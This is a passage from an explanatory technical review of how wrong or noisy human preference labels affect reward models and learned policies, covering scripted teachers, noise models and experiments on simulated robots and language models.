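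Siththaranjan and colleagues were mainly interested in what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. Suppose labellers compare clips of a car taking a corner on a tight, middle or wide line. 60% of them prefer the tight line, then the middle, then the wide. The other 40% prefer the middle line, then the wide, then the tight. The tight line wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The middle line wins 40% of its comparisons with the tight line and all of those with the wide one, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks it first. If the data contained no clips of wide turns, the model would rank the tight line first. The ranking of the tight and middle lines therefore depends on whether people also saw the wide one, even though nobody made a mistake.

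Pooling can also hide how much an outcome matters to a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to one user in five and -1 point to each of the other four, its average value is 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to avoid it. Comparisons still preserve the order of the average values if the variation between labellers follows the same distribution for every option and is independent across options. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone.

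They found a practical case in HH-RLHF, where some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness comparisons for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. The harmlessness model wasn't a usable alternative, since it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The result fits the theory but doesn't show that the Borda rule alone was responsible, because the real data didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

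### Near-certain preferences

An error has the largest effect on the learned return when the preference is almost unanimous. If everyone would prefer a safe clip to a crash, one slip in 1,000 answers gives a margin of 6.91 between their learned returns, and one in 100 gives 4.60. With no slips, there is no best finite margin, because a larger one always lowers the loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* traces the exact condition for a finite solution to Ford's work in 1957. In practice, stopping training or penalizing large scores keeps the margin finite, so the size of the crash penalty depends partly on technical choices unrelated to how bad people think a crash is.

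Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what this does to comparisons that the model has to infer. If it has learned the probabilities that i beats k and that k beats j, the Bradley-Terry model fixes the probability that i beats j. Their theorem concerns how quickly the third probability changes when one of the others does. For any number M, however large, there are probabilities near 0 or 1 at which the inferred preference changes more than M times as fast as the learned one. The result holds for any smooth preference model that depends only on differences in score. For the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of change is

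p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [p_ik(1 − p_ik)],

where p_ij is the probability that i beats j and p_ik the probability that i beats k. The rate is high when p_ik is close to 0 or 1 but p_ij is not. Two extreme preferences that point the same way cause no trouble, because the inferred preference is then extreme as well. The sensitive case is one where i and j both beat k almost every time, and the model must work out which of them is better.

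Xu and Kankanhalli's numerical example can describe two clean drives and a crash. The first drive beats the crash 99% of the time and the second beats it 98% of the time. In odds, that is 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the first drive should beat the second with odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Suppose two training runs learn slightly different probabilities that the first drive beats the crash, 0.9999 and 0.9801. The odds are then 9,999 to 1 in one run and about 49 to 1 in the other. Dividing each by the second drive's odds of 49 to 1 gives the first drive a 0.995 probability of beating the second in the first run and 0.50 in the other. A difference of two percentage points in how often the first drive beats the crash therefore changes its predicted chance of beating the second drive from even to nearly certain. Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 instead of 0.995 in the example and 0.95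 in a later passage, but their own formula gives 0.995, so the effect is slightly larger than they state.

Few datasets could measure such a difference precisely. In 100 comparisons with the crash, the two values correspond to 2 losses and 0.01 losses on average, so a couple of wrong answers could remove the first drive's entire advantage. Heavy uniform noise makes the inference less sensitive because it keeps all probabilities away from 0 and 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the rate of change can't exceed about 1.6. But the noise does this by shrinking the margins, including the one that keeps the car away from a crash.

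Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strongest preferences. They think the sensitivity may be worth accepting in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. This argument is relevant to schemes that reserve labels of 0 and 1 for safety.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained systems behave this way by using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples. The second beat the third in a share that varied from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. After training, they asked each model 200 times whether it preferred the first or the third. Comparatively small changes in the training data moved the models from almost never choosing one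 of these animals over the other to almost always choosing it. But some of the large swings occurred where the formula does not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in training explain the mismatch.

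## How is robustness tested in simulation?

To measure how wrong answers affect a policy, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and how good the resulting behaviour is. They usually know neither when the labels come from humans, so most experiments use a task that already has a reward function. The researchers hide this function from the learning system, but use it to generate the answers and to grade the resulting behaviour.

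The standard test has five steps:

1. Choose a task with a known reward, such as making a simulated robot walk.
2. Have a program, the scripted teacher, compare pairs of segments and prefer the one with the higher true return.
3. Corrupt a chosen share of its answers.
4. Train a reward model on the corrupted answers and a policy on the reward model.
5. Run the policy and add up the true reward it earns.

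Repeating the last two steps with uncorrupted answers gives a baseline, and the difference between the two results measures the damage caused by the corrupted answers. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) ran the current form of this test in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their scripted teacher compared true returns in simulated walking and running tasks. They corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and averaged the results over five runs. They write the chance of a wrong answer as a function of the two segments being compared. If that function is constant, the noise is uniform, which is the case most earlier work tested. They also built teachers that err more on some comparisons than on others.

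### B-Pref's scripted teacher

Many of these tests build on B-Pref, in which Lee and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a program because testing every new algorithm on real people would take too long. For each query, the program determines, in order, whether to skip it, whether to call a tie, which side to prefer, and whether to reverse that preference to simulate a mistake. Five settings control these steps.

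The first, β, controls randomness. The teacher prefers the first segment with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the true returns. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the higher return. B-Pref's random teacher has β = 1, which is the Bradley-Terry model. It errs 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Its overall error rate therefore depends on the scale of the task's rewards, so β = 1 may mean a careless teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another.

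The second setting, γ, gives the teacher a short memory. It replaces each return with a weighted sum,

G = Σ γ^(H − t) × r_t,

where H is the number of steps in the clip and r_t the reward at step t. With γ = 1 every step counts equally. B-Pref's forgetful teacher has γ = 0.9, so in a 50-step clip the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. If a robot stumbles at the start and then walks well, the stumble hardly affects the answer. This teacher never contradicts itself, because it ranks all clips by one fixed formula, but its ranking differs from the one that the true reward gives.

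The teacher skips a query if both clips earn less than one threshold, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth choosing. It records a tie if the two returns differ by less than a second threshold. Each threshold is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so both rise as the policy improves. If the policy earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 20 and each threshold is 2.

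The last setting, ε, is the chance that the teacher reports the wrong side. B-Pref's careless teacher has ε = 0.1 and is otherwise perfect, so it produces uniform noise with a flip rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one flaw to separate the flaws' effects. They acknowledge that a single flaw may not describe a real person, and the program can combine several.

The score is the normalised return, which is the average true return of the policy trained on preferences divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. If the first earns 720 and the second 900, the normalised return is 0.80. For robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues used the success rate instead.

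The experiments tested two algorithms on four tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and making a robot arm press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped queries or called ties, but they often did poorly with the careless and random ones. The random teacher's errors follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Using the right formula removes the bias as the number of answers grows, but the reward model can still be inaccurate when it learns from a limited number of noisy answers.

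On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped queries or called ties produced better policies than the perfect teacher. A plausible reason is that a perfect teacher gives a label of 1 or 0 even when two clips are almost equally good, which trains the reward model to separate them as strongly as a walk and a fall. Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries on this robot. Choosing those about which the reward model was most uncertain produced more ties but also higher returns, which suggests that ties can be useful answers.

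This may seem to conflict with the drawer experiment of Bakshi and Bose, where leaving out close pairs ruined the policy. But the teacher that calls ties keeps the close pairs in the training data, and the one that skips queries drops pairs of poor clips, whether or not they are close. (Lee and colleagues describe the skipped queries at one point as pairs of similar behaviours, but their algorithm skips a query only when both returns are low.)

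Kim, Lee and colleagues still used these teachers in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026). They simulated 30 users who each gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency, and who labelled single clips as good or bad. For each label, the software applied one of B-Pref's five flaws, chosen at random. This altered 16% of the labels at one noise level and 28% at the other. Their method, which groups users with similar tastes, largely kept its lead over the alternatives at both levels. They have not yet tested it with real people.

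### Synthetic drivers

An older line of work used simulated cars and much simpler reward functions. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) defined the reward for each drive as a weighted sum of four features: the car's distance from the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. They drew random weights to serve as a synthetic driver's true preferences, had that driver answer queries without error, and checked how closely the learned weights matched the true ones.

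Their score was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights,

alignment = (w_true · w_learned) / (|w_true| |w_learned|).

The alignment between the learned and true weights is 1 if they have the same proportions, about 0 on average if the learned weights are random, and −1 if they are exactly reversed. A learned reward can have a high alignment and still be seriously wrong. For example, if a driver's true weights are 2 for speed, 2 for staying in lane and 1 for avoiding other cars, and the learned weights are 2, 2 and 0, the alignment is 8 / (3 × 2.83), or 0.94, even though the learned reward gives no weight to avoiding other cars.

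*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) added a second score, relative reward. This is the true reward of the drive that is best under the learned weights, divided by the true reward of the drive that is best under the true weights. It measures the driving itself, but only in the situations tested. On an empty road, the learned weights in the example would choose the same drive as the true weights and have a relative reward of 1, and the fault would appear only when another car was in the way.

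Wilde and colleagues tested 284 synthetic drivers in a version of the simulator with ten features. The drivers could prefer either of two paths or call them about equal. After 20 well-chosen queries, the average alignment was 0.77 but the relative reward was 0.97. (A table in the appendix gives 0.79 and 0.98.) Several sets of weights can lead to the same drive, so a rough estimate may be good enough. Before the first query, alignment was about 0 and the relative reward was about 0.5, so a relative reward of 0.5 meant the system had learned nothing.

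The noise in this experiment could turn a driver's preference into "about equal", or "about equal" into a preference, but it almost never reversed a preference. Each driver had a position on a slider from −1 to 1, to which the software added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before rounding to −1, 0 or 1. To reverse a preference, the noise had to push the slider from one side of the centre to beyond 0.5 on the other, which is at least five standard deviations and happens less than once in a million answers. In a second set of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, both scores were lower.

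### What scripted answers leave out

Real people were noisier than either set of synthetic drivers. When Wilde and colleagues fitted their noise model to three pilot participants, the best-fitting value was 0.35. They suspect the value is this high because the model is inaccurate. People's answers may depart from the true reward in ways that the noise added to a simulation doesn't include.

People may also disagree with the designer about what the reward should be. Ten people answered 150 queries each in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator. One preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near-misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. The first may have had an unusual preference, while the second seems to have judged the picture differently. A test based on a known reward would count both people's answers as errors. A scripted driver with an error-free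 view of the simulation would not give such answers.

Human answers are hard to imitate in simulation, as the pen-handling task shows, where human labels contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time. To study the effect of such labels, Yang and colleagues added synthetic noise to four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. All the preference-based methods did worse as the noise rate approached 50%, and the researchers concluded that label quality was the main limit on their method in the pen task. But if the synthetic noise consisted of random reversals, it only made the labels less informative and did not reproduce the other criterion that the human labellers seem to have followed.

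Scripted teachers also have better information about the task than people do. B-Pref's program reads the true reward at every step, so it can't overlook a small object in an image, as a person might. Lee and colleagues tested only tasks in which the true reward gave frequent feedback and the learning system received measurements such as the robot's joint positions instead of images. They didn't test whether a learned reward still works when the robot's surroundings change.

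### Which measure shows the damage?

A test can also miss damage because of what it measures. When Wu reversed labels in HH-RLHF at random, the reward margin shrank long before pairwise accuracy fell much. (Wu also reversed labels on selected kinds of pair, which had different effects.)

The smaller model's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points at a flip rate of 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. At 16%, the margin had halved but accuracy had fallen by only about two points, which a developer watching only accuracy might easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. A more sensitive statistical test, which compares a corrupted model with a clean one pair by pair, told them apart 64% of the time at a flip rate of 10% and every time from 20% upwards. But it requires a model trained on clean labels, which developers don't normally have.

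Neither accuracy nor margin measures behaviour, so Wu also used the reward models to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked its highest-scoring answer from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64 (best-of-N). Wu used the score from the reward model trained on the original labels as the measure of true quality. When the labels were uncorrupted, choosing the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335. At a flip rate of 50%, it was effectively no better than picking an answer at random.

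The score that each reward model gave to its own choices nevertheless rose with the number of answers, even at 50%. This is unavoidable because the highest of a set of scores tends to rise as the set grows, whatever the scores measure. For example, the highest of 64 random numbers from a normal distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. So a policy's rising score under its own reward model is not evidence that its behaviour is improving.

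Best-of-N is a mild test because it only selects among answers that an unchanged language model has already written. Training a policy against the reward models gives more room to exploit their errors, but Wu did not do this. The judge had also learned from the same human labels and gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, so higher scores from it don't necessarily mean that the answers are better for users.

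### What does a noise rate of 50% mean?

Experiments with the same stated noise rate may contain very different numbers of wrong labels, because some researchers reverse the selected labels while others replace them with random ones. A random replacement is often correct by chance, so if there are two possible answers, replacing half the labels at random reverses only about a quarter of all labels. Counting every reversed label as wrong assumes that each comparison has a clear winner and that all the labels were correct to begin with.

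| Procedure applied to half the labels | Correct | Tie | Reversed | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse them | 50% | 0% | 50% | None |
| Replace with one of two answers at random | 75% | 0% | 25% | Half |
| Replace with one of three answers at random, including a tie | 67% | 17% | 17% | Half |

The signal is how far the average label for the better segment exceeds one half, as a share of that excess without noise. The last two procedures leave the same signal because a tie has the same effect on training as half a correct label and half a reversed one. By the counting rule from the previous section, about four times as many labels would make up for either procedure, but no number of labels would make up for reversing half the labels.

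The starting point matters too. A scripted teacher can begin with no errors at all, whereas Wu's reversals came on top of the mistakes already in HH-RLHF. If a share e₀ of the original labels is wrong and a share s is then reversed at random, the total is

e₀(1 − s) + s(1 − e₀).

If 10–15% of the original labels are already wrong, as Wu estimates, a flip rate of 30% would bring the total share of wrong labels to about 35%. If a quarter were wrong at the start, the total would be 40%.

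*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a third kind of figure. Of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% differed from those a noiseless teacher would have given. The training formula allows for these errors, so with enough labels they don't distort the learned margins, whereas uniform noise at the same rate would prevent any margin from exceeding 0.68. Kim and colleagues' figure of 28% is different again because it combines mistakes with the effects of short memory, skips and ties.

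### Tests that can detect unsafe behaviour

Most of these scores combine good and bad outcomes in one number. The racing game used by Kazantzidis and colleagues, for example, awards 10 points for each new tile of track and deducts 1 for driving onto the grass or kerb, so one more tile offsets ten penalties. If corrupted feedback makes the car faster but more reckless, its return may not change. A test that can detect this has to count unsafe events separately from the return, and preferably count each kind of event, since touching the kerb is less serious than crashing.

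Averaging over runs can also hide danger. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier, but if one run in ten produces a policy that keeps falling over, the published figure may not reflect it. Detecting rare accidents also takes many trials. Kim and colleagues ran 20 episodes per policy to estimate average satisfaction. That may be enough for an average, but 20 episodes without a crash would still be compatible with a crash rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

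Results also depend on which labels happen to be corrupted. Suppose that 50 of 500 queries are critical, meaning that at least one segment passes through an unsafe state, and that a researcher reverses exactly 100 labels at random. On average, 10 of the critical labels will be wrong, but the number will commonly be anywhere from 5 to 15. Two experiments with the same flip rate can therefore differ threefold in the number of errors about safety. Retraining on the same corrupted labels doesn't reveal this variation, so the researcher has to corrupt several different random sets of labels and ideally train more than once on each.

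*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* instead kept one set of noisy labels fixed throughout training. It also used the same order of comparisons and the same initial model with and without noise. This method is good for isolating the effect of that particular set of errors, but it can't show how much the result would vary with another set.

Many tasks have no true reward for scoring the policy, so researchers have to ask people or measure something people have said they want. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, tested their method on a simulated motorway, first with a scripted expert and then with 22 people. Participants stated their preferred speed and lane beforehand and rated the driving afterwards. Among those who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed differed from the stated preference by 8% with the new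 method, compared with 15% and 11% for two alternatives. However, the researchers had told participants to be consistent, which discourages the contradictions that a robustness test should include, and they did not measure collisions.

Researchers can also check how well the reward model predicts people's answers to new queries, but good predictions don't guarantee better behaviour. In a study with 18 people, Wilde and colleagues compared learning from a slider with learning from three-way choices, using random queries for both. The slider led to much better predictions, but participants rated the resulting robot movements 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the choices, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kazantzidis and colleagues collected preferences from real people and used the game's own reward only as a known standard for evaluating the driving.

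## How much error can a policy survive, and which errors hurt most?

Simulated robots still learn to walk and run when one label in ten is wrong at random, but most of that ability is gone when four in ten are wrong. Li and colleagues measured the decline on three standard simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah (a flat runner with one front and one hind leg) and a quadruped. The table gives the average true return over five runs, out of a possible 1,000.

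| Robot | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Half-cheetah | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |

As the error rate rose from 10% to 40%, the walker lost about six-sevenths of its return and the half-cheetah about half. Individual runs varied widely, and at 30% the walker's returns averaged 363 with a standard deviation of 177. The results start at 10%, so they don't show the effect of lower error rates.

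The researchers trained these robots with RIME, which defends against wrong labels by filtering out those that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions and reversing the most suspicious ones. The filter did little for the walker. With PEBBLE, which has no filter, the walker's return fell from 864 to 127 over the same range.

The earlier counting rule, under which each label counts as (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, roughly explains why the decline is so steep. The walker and the half-cheetah learned from 1,000 queries each, equivalent to about 640 clean labels at 10% flips, 360 at 20%, 160 at 30% and only 40 at 40%. The rule can't predict how many labels a task needs, though. The quadruped's 4,000 queries were still equivalent to 160 clean labels at 40% flips, but it earned 102, while the walker earned 363 with the same equivalent number at 30% flips.

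Other training methods may tolerate more errors. Yang and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled recordings to learn how a robot moves, then used 2,000 comparisons to pick out the desired behaviour. Their walker's performance dropped noticeably only when the flip rate reached 20%. Their quadruped's performance declined gradually up to that rate but remained better than that of the alternatives they tested. The network probably had less to learn from the comparisons because it had already learned the basic movements.

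### Language models

Reward models for language seem more robust, though part of the difference comes from how researchers count errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced a share of these labels with random levels and tested the reward model on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons with known answers. Its average accuracy was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% of them randomised, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532, close to chance, with 100%.

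A label replaced with a random level falls on the wrong side three times in seven and on a tie once in seven. Randomising half of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of them and leaves as much signal as flipping 25%. By that measure, the reward model's 0.757 belongs somewhere between the 20% and 30% columns of the robot table.

The same researchers also moved labels up or down by a single level, which did almost no harm. Accuracy was 0.846 even when they shifted every label. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The researchers call these shifts systematic, but up and down were equally likely, so they largely cancelled out, and a labeller who always exaggerates would be a harder test.

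The shift experiment is also a guide to how much the scores vary by chance. Accuracy was 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846 as the share of shifted labels rose from 25% to 100%, with no trend. The score of 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomised is barely below that range, but 0.757 is clearly below it.

Noise reduced accuracy more on some kinds of comparison than on others. With half of the labels randomised, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. However, the noise affected all kinds of label equally, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if people made most of their errors on safety questions.

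In an earlier experiment, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how errors in preference labels harm a trained policy. They used DPO to train small language models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful answers in conversation. They used a larger reward model to define the correct labels and to judge how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

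At noise rates below 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models won more than half of the comparisons at a noise rate of 45%, but slightly fewer than half at 50%, where the labels were random.

The counting rule predicts this steepening, since making up for flips takes 25 times as many labels when 40% are flipped and 100 times as many at 45%. The rule may also explain why the language models still improved somewhat at 45%, while the walker was nearly helpless at 40%. The summarisation task had about 93,000 training prompts, with four pairs of answers for each. If every prompt was used, that is over 370,000 labels, which at 45% flips would be worth about 3,700 clean ones. The language models could also write summaries before this training, whereas the robots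 had to learn their task from the learned reward.

Gao and colleagues also concluded that the rate of errors mattered but the type did not, a finding that newer work has revised. They compared three types of error. The first was uniform flips. The second followed the Bradley-Terry formula with adjustable randomness, as in B-Pref, so errors fell mostly on close comparisons. The third came from adding random amounts to both answers' scores before comparing them.

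In all three cases, the better answer was still more likely than the worse one to win any given comparison, so enough labels of any of these types would show which answer is better. In 2026, researchers tested errors that make the worse option win reliably within a whole class of comparisons, and found that the type of error made a large difference.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors whose probability depends on what is being compared are called structured noise. Real mistakes probably have such a pattern. Pan and colleagues, for example, argue that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Li and colleagues built several patterns into their scripted teacher:

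- Similarity noise affects clips with nearly the same recorded movements. In one version, the chance of an error is 1/d², up to a maximum of 1, where d is the distance between the two recordings. Clips at a distance of 2 get a wrong label 25% of the time, and clips at a distance of 5 only 4% of the time.
- Magnitude noise affects clips that differ strongly in one physical quantity, such as the force at the joints. The idea is that jerky motion confuses a human judge. (The printed formula gives an average error rate of one half over the two possible orders of the clips, so the researchers must have adjusted it to reach rates of 10% to 40%.)
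- Margin noise affects clips to which the current reward model gives nearly equal returns. At a rate of 30%, the teacher reverses every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest predicted difference. The affected pairs change as the reward model learns.
- Hybrid noise combines the margin criterion with similarity or magnitude. Each pair gets a weighted sum of two scores, and the pairs with the highest totals get wrong labels.

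In these tests, margin noise hurt the half-cheetah more than uniform noise did. At a noise rate of 30%, its return was 182 under margin noise and 473 under uniform noise. At 40%, the gap widened, with returns of 2 and 309. Errors on physically similar clips seemed much less harmful than uniform noise. At 40%, the walker's return was 360 with these errors and 120 under uniform noise.

The half-cheetah result is well outside the variation between runs. The walker result is less certain, because the returns had standard deviations of 166 and 104 over only five runs each, and because it's among the most favourable of dozens of comparisons. The researchers also tested three robot-arm tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, hammering and pressing a button. With six tasks and four noise rates, most patterns can be compared with uniform noise 24 times using the published averages. The next table shows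 how often each pattern did more harm than uniform noise.

| Pattern of errors | Worse than uniform, walking and running | Worse than uniform, arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Magnitude | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Margin | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Similarity and margin | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Magnitude and margin | 12 of 12 | Not reported |

Similarity noise did more harm than uniform noise in 18 of 24 comparisons, and margin noise did in 19. In the hammering task, with errors on just 10% of labels, the return was 1,378 when the errors fell on similar clips and 4,058 when they were uniform. The walker at error rates of 20% to 40% was one of the few exceptions, but its advantage under similarity noise depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they compared versions of the recordings compressed by a neural network, its return at 40% was 94 instead of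 360.

Margin noise was also sometimes less harmful than uniform noise, as it was for the walker at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Magnitude noise combined with margin noise was worse than uniform noise in every case, but the researchers tried several weightings and reported the most harmful one for each robot and noise rate, which would make any pattern look more harmful. The comparisons in each row also share the same uniform runs, so an unusually good or bad uniform result affects every comparison in that row.

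### A teacher that was wrong 46% of the time

A real labeller's errors may not match any of these formulas, so Li and colleagues also tested teachers that were vision-language models, AI systems that can answer questions about images. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The teacher saw two images from a task and chose the one closer to the goal. The researchers left out pairs when the teacher was unsure.

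In one task, a cart had to keep a pole upright, and in the other, a robot arm had to push a football into a goal. Returns in the pole task are negative, and closer to zero is better. For comparison, the researchers trained policies on labels with the same share of uniform errors.

| Task and teacher | Wrong labels | Return with the teacher's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
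| Pole, 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7 billion | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32 billion | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72 billion | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest teacher was wrong on 46% of the pole comparisons, yet the cart learned to balance the pole fairly well. When errors at the same rate were spread evenly across all comparisons, the cart failed completely. Most of the teacher's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, such as one with the pole leaning slightly left and another with it leaning slightly right.

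Such poor labels can still be useful. Suppose that a teacher is always right about obvious pairs, which make up 8% of the total, and guesses on the rest. It will be wrong 46% of the time, but one label in every 12 will be clean. If errors were equally likely on every pair, at the same 46% rate, it would take about 140 labels to match one clean label. The teacher's clean labels also cover the comparisons that matter most, between an upright pole and a fallen one, while the guesses only teach the reward model that two similar angles are about equally good.

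This advantage appeared only at the highest error rate. The two larger teachers made far fewer mistakes on the pole task, but policies trained on their feedback did worse than policies trained with uniform noise at the same error rates. The researchers ran the larger teachers only once, so the differences may be due to chance. They also report that the smallest teacher led to the fastest learning, but final returns were higher with the larger ones.

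None of the teachers produced a policy that solved the football task, and neither did uniform noise at the same rates. Many mistakes again involved similar images, but some were more serious. In one pair, the teacher described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. The two images may have looked much alike, but only one showed success.

### Reversing the close calls

A test on language data seems to contradict the pole result. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both reward models tested, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact.

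In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed the preferred answer in 40% of the held-out comparisons. Reversing the clear pairs changed it in 23%, about the same as the 20% from reversing a random 30% of labels. Reversing a random half of the labels, which removes the signal entirely, changed it in 44%.

If a reward model had fully learned the reversed labels for the targeted 30% of pairs and was otherwise unaffected, it would have changed its choice on about 30% of similar held-out pairs. Reversing the close pairs changed more of its choices than that, so the damage must have spread to other comparisons. Reversing the clear pairs changed fewer, so the model can't have fully learned the reversed labels.

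A simple count of the labels suggests the opposite. Suppose people prefer the better answer 90% of the time in a third of the pairs, 70% in another third and 55% in the last. The better answer then leads by 80, 40 and 10 percentage points, an average of 43. Reversing the labels on the closest third lowers the average lead to 37 points. Reversing them on the clearest third turns it into a deficit of 10 points, so the labels as a whole favour the worse answers.

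Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls, but this doesn't explain why reversing the labels on clear pairs did so little harm. Correct labels do affect the model more when the pair is close, but a reversed label has its strongest effect when the model already ranks the pair confidently.

The measure itself may be a source of confusion. The paper doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or how the test treated pairs that this model ranked against their labels. A reward model trained on the original labels disagrees with about a third of the held-out ones, so this choice could greatly change which pairs count as having a small margin. The result still needs an explanation, because it held up in five runs of the smaller model and three of the larger one and so is probably not due to chance variation in training.

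### Can these results be reconciled?

Part of the conflict may come from two meanings of "close". Clips that look alike usually have similar true rewards, so Li and colleagues think a wrong answer about them does little damage. But clips with similar predicted rewards can show very different behavior. Early in training, a reward model may give the same return to a good stride and a fall. If a teacher then says the fall is better, the model learns the opposite of what it most needed to learn. This fits the half-cheetah results. With 40% of answers wrong, the half-cheetah earned 270 when the errors fell on clips that looked alike and 2 when they fell on clips with similar predicted returns.

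The arm tasks fit this account less well, because errors on similar clips did a lot of harm there. This is probably because a small movement can decide whether an arm presses the button or misses it. The same may be true of the close pairs that the planner needed in the drawer experiment. The harm from an error probably depends on how much the two options differ in true reward, which neither similar appearance nor similar predicted return reliably indicates. This account doesn't explain Wu's result either, because if the margins came from a trained reward model, pairs with small margins should mostly have been close in quality too.

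RIME's filter also exaggerates the contrast between the robot results. The filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction. If the model gives the better clip a 95% chance of winning, a wrong label has a loss of 3.0 and a right one a loss of 0.05, so the wrong label is easy to detect. But margin noise consists entirely of errors on pairs that the model scores about equally. If the model gives both clips a 50% chance, either label has a loss of 0.69, and the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one.

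With PEBBLE, which has no filter, the half-cheetah's returns at a 30% error rate were 322 with margin noise and 466 with uniform noise, a gap half as large as before. The walker's advantage from similarity noise at 40% disappeared, with returns of 94 and 127, although RUNE, another method without a filter, preserved most of it. Li and colleagues also designed errors to get past the filter by reversing labels where the reward model already leaned towards the wrong answer. These errors reduced the half-cheetah's return at 40% to 26, but they harmed the walker less than uniform noise did at every rate. Evading the filter is therefore only part of the explanation.

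More generally, additional labels can make up for errors scattered over many comparisons, but not for the reversal of a whole class. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scattered errors made a third of the noisy labels differ from those of a perfect teacher, but the benefit of additional data followed the same formula as with perfect labels. As long as the policy may move far enough from its starting point, the gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only about 40%. But the paper proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of noise changes only the size of the gain, not how it grows with M.

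When a whole class is reversed, the reward model can also extend the error to new cases if the class has a recognisable feature. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this with a language model by reversing labels according to answer length, so that shorter answers seemed better. Dr. DPO, a training method designed to withstand noise, ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly than ordinary DPO at reversal rates of 20% and above. A method designed for scattered mistakes can evidently do worse than no defence when the mistakes follow a rule.

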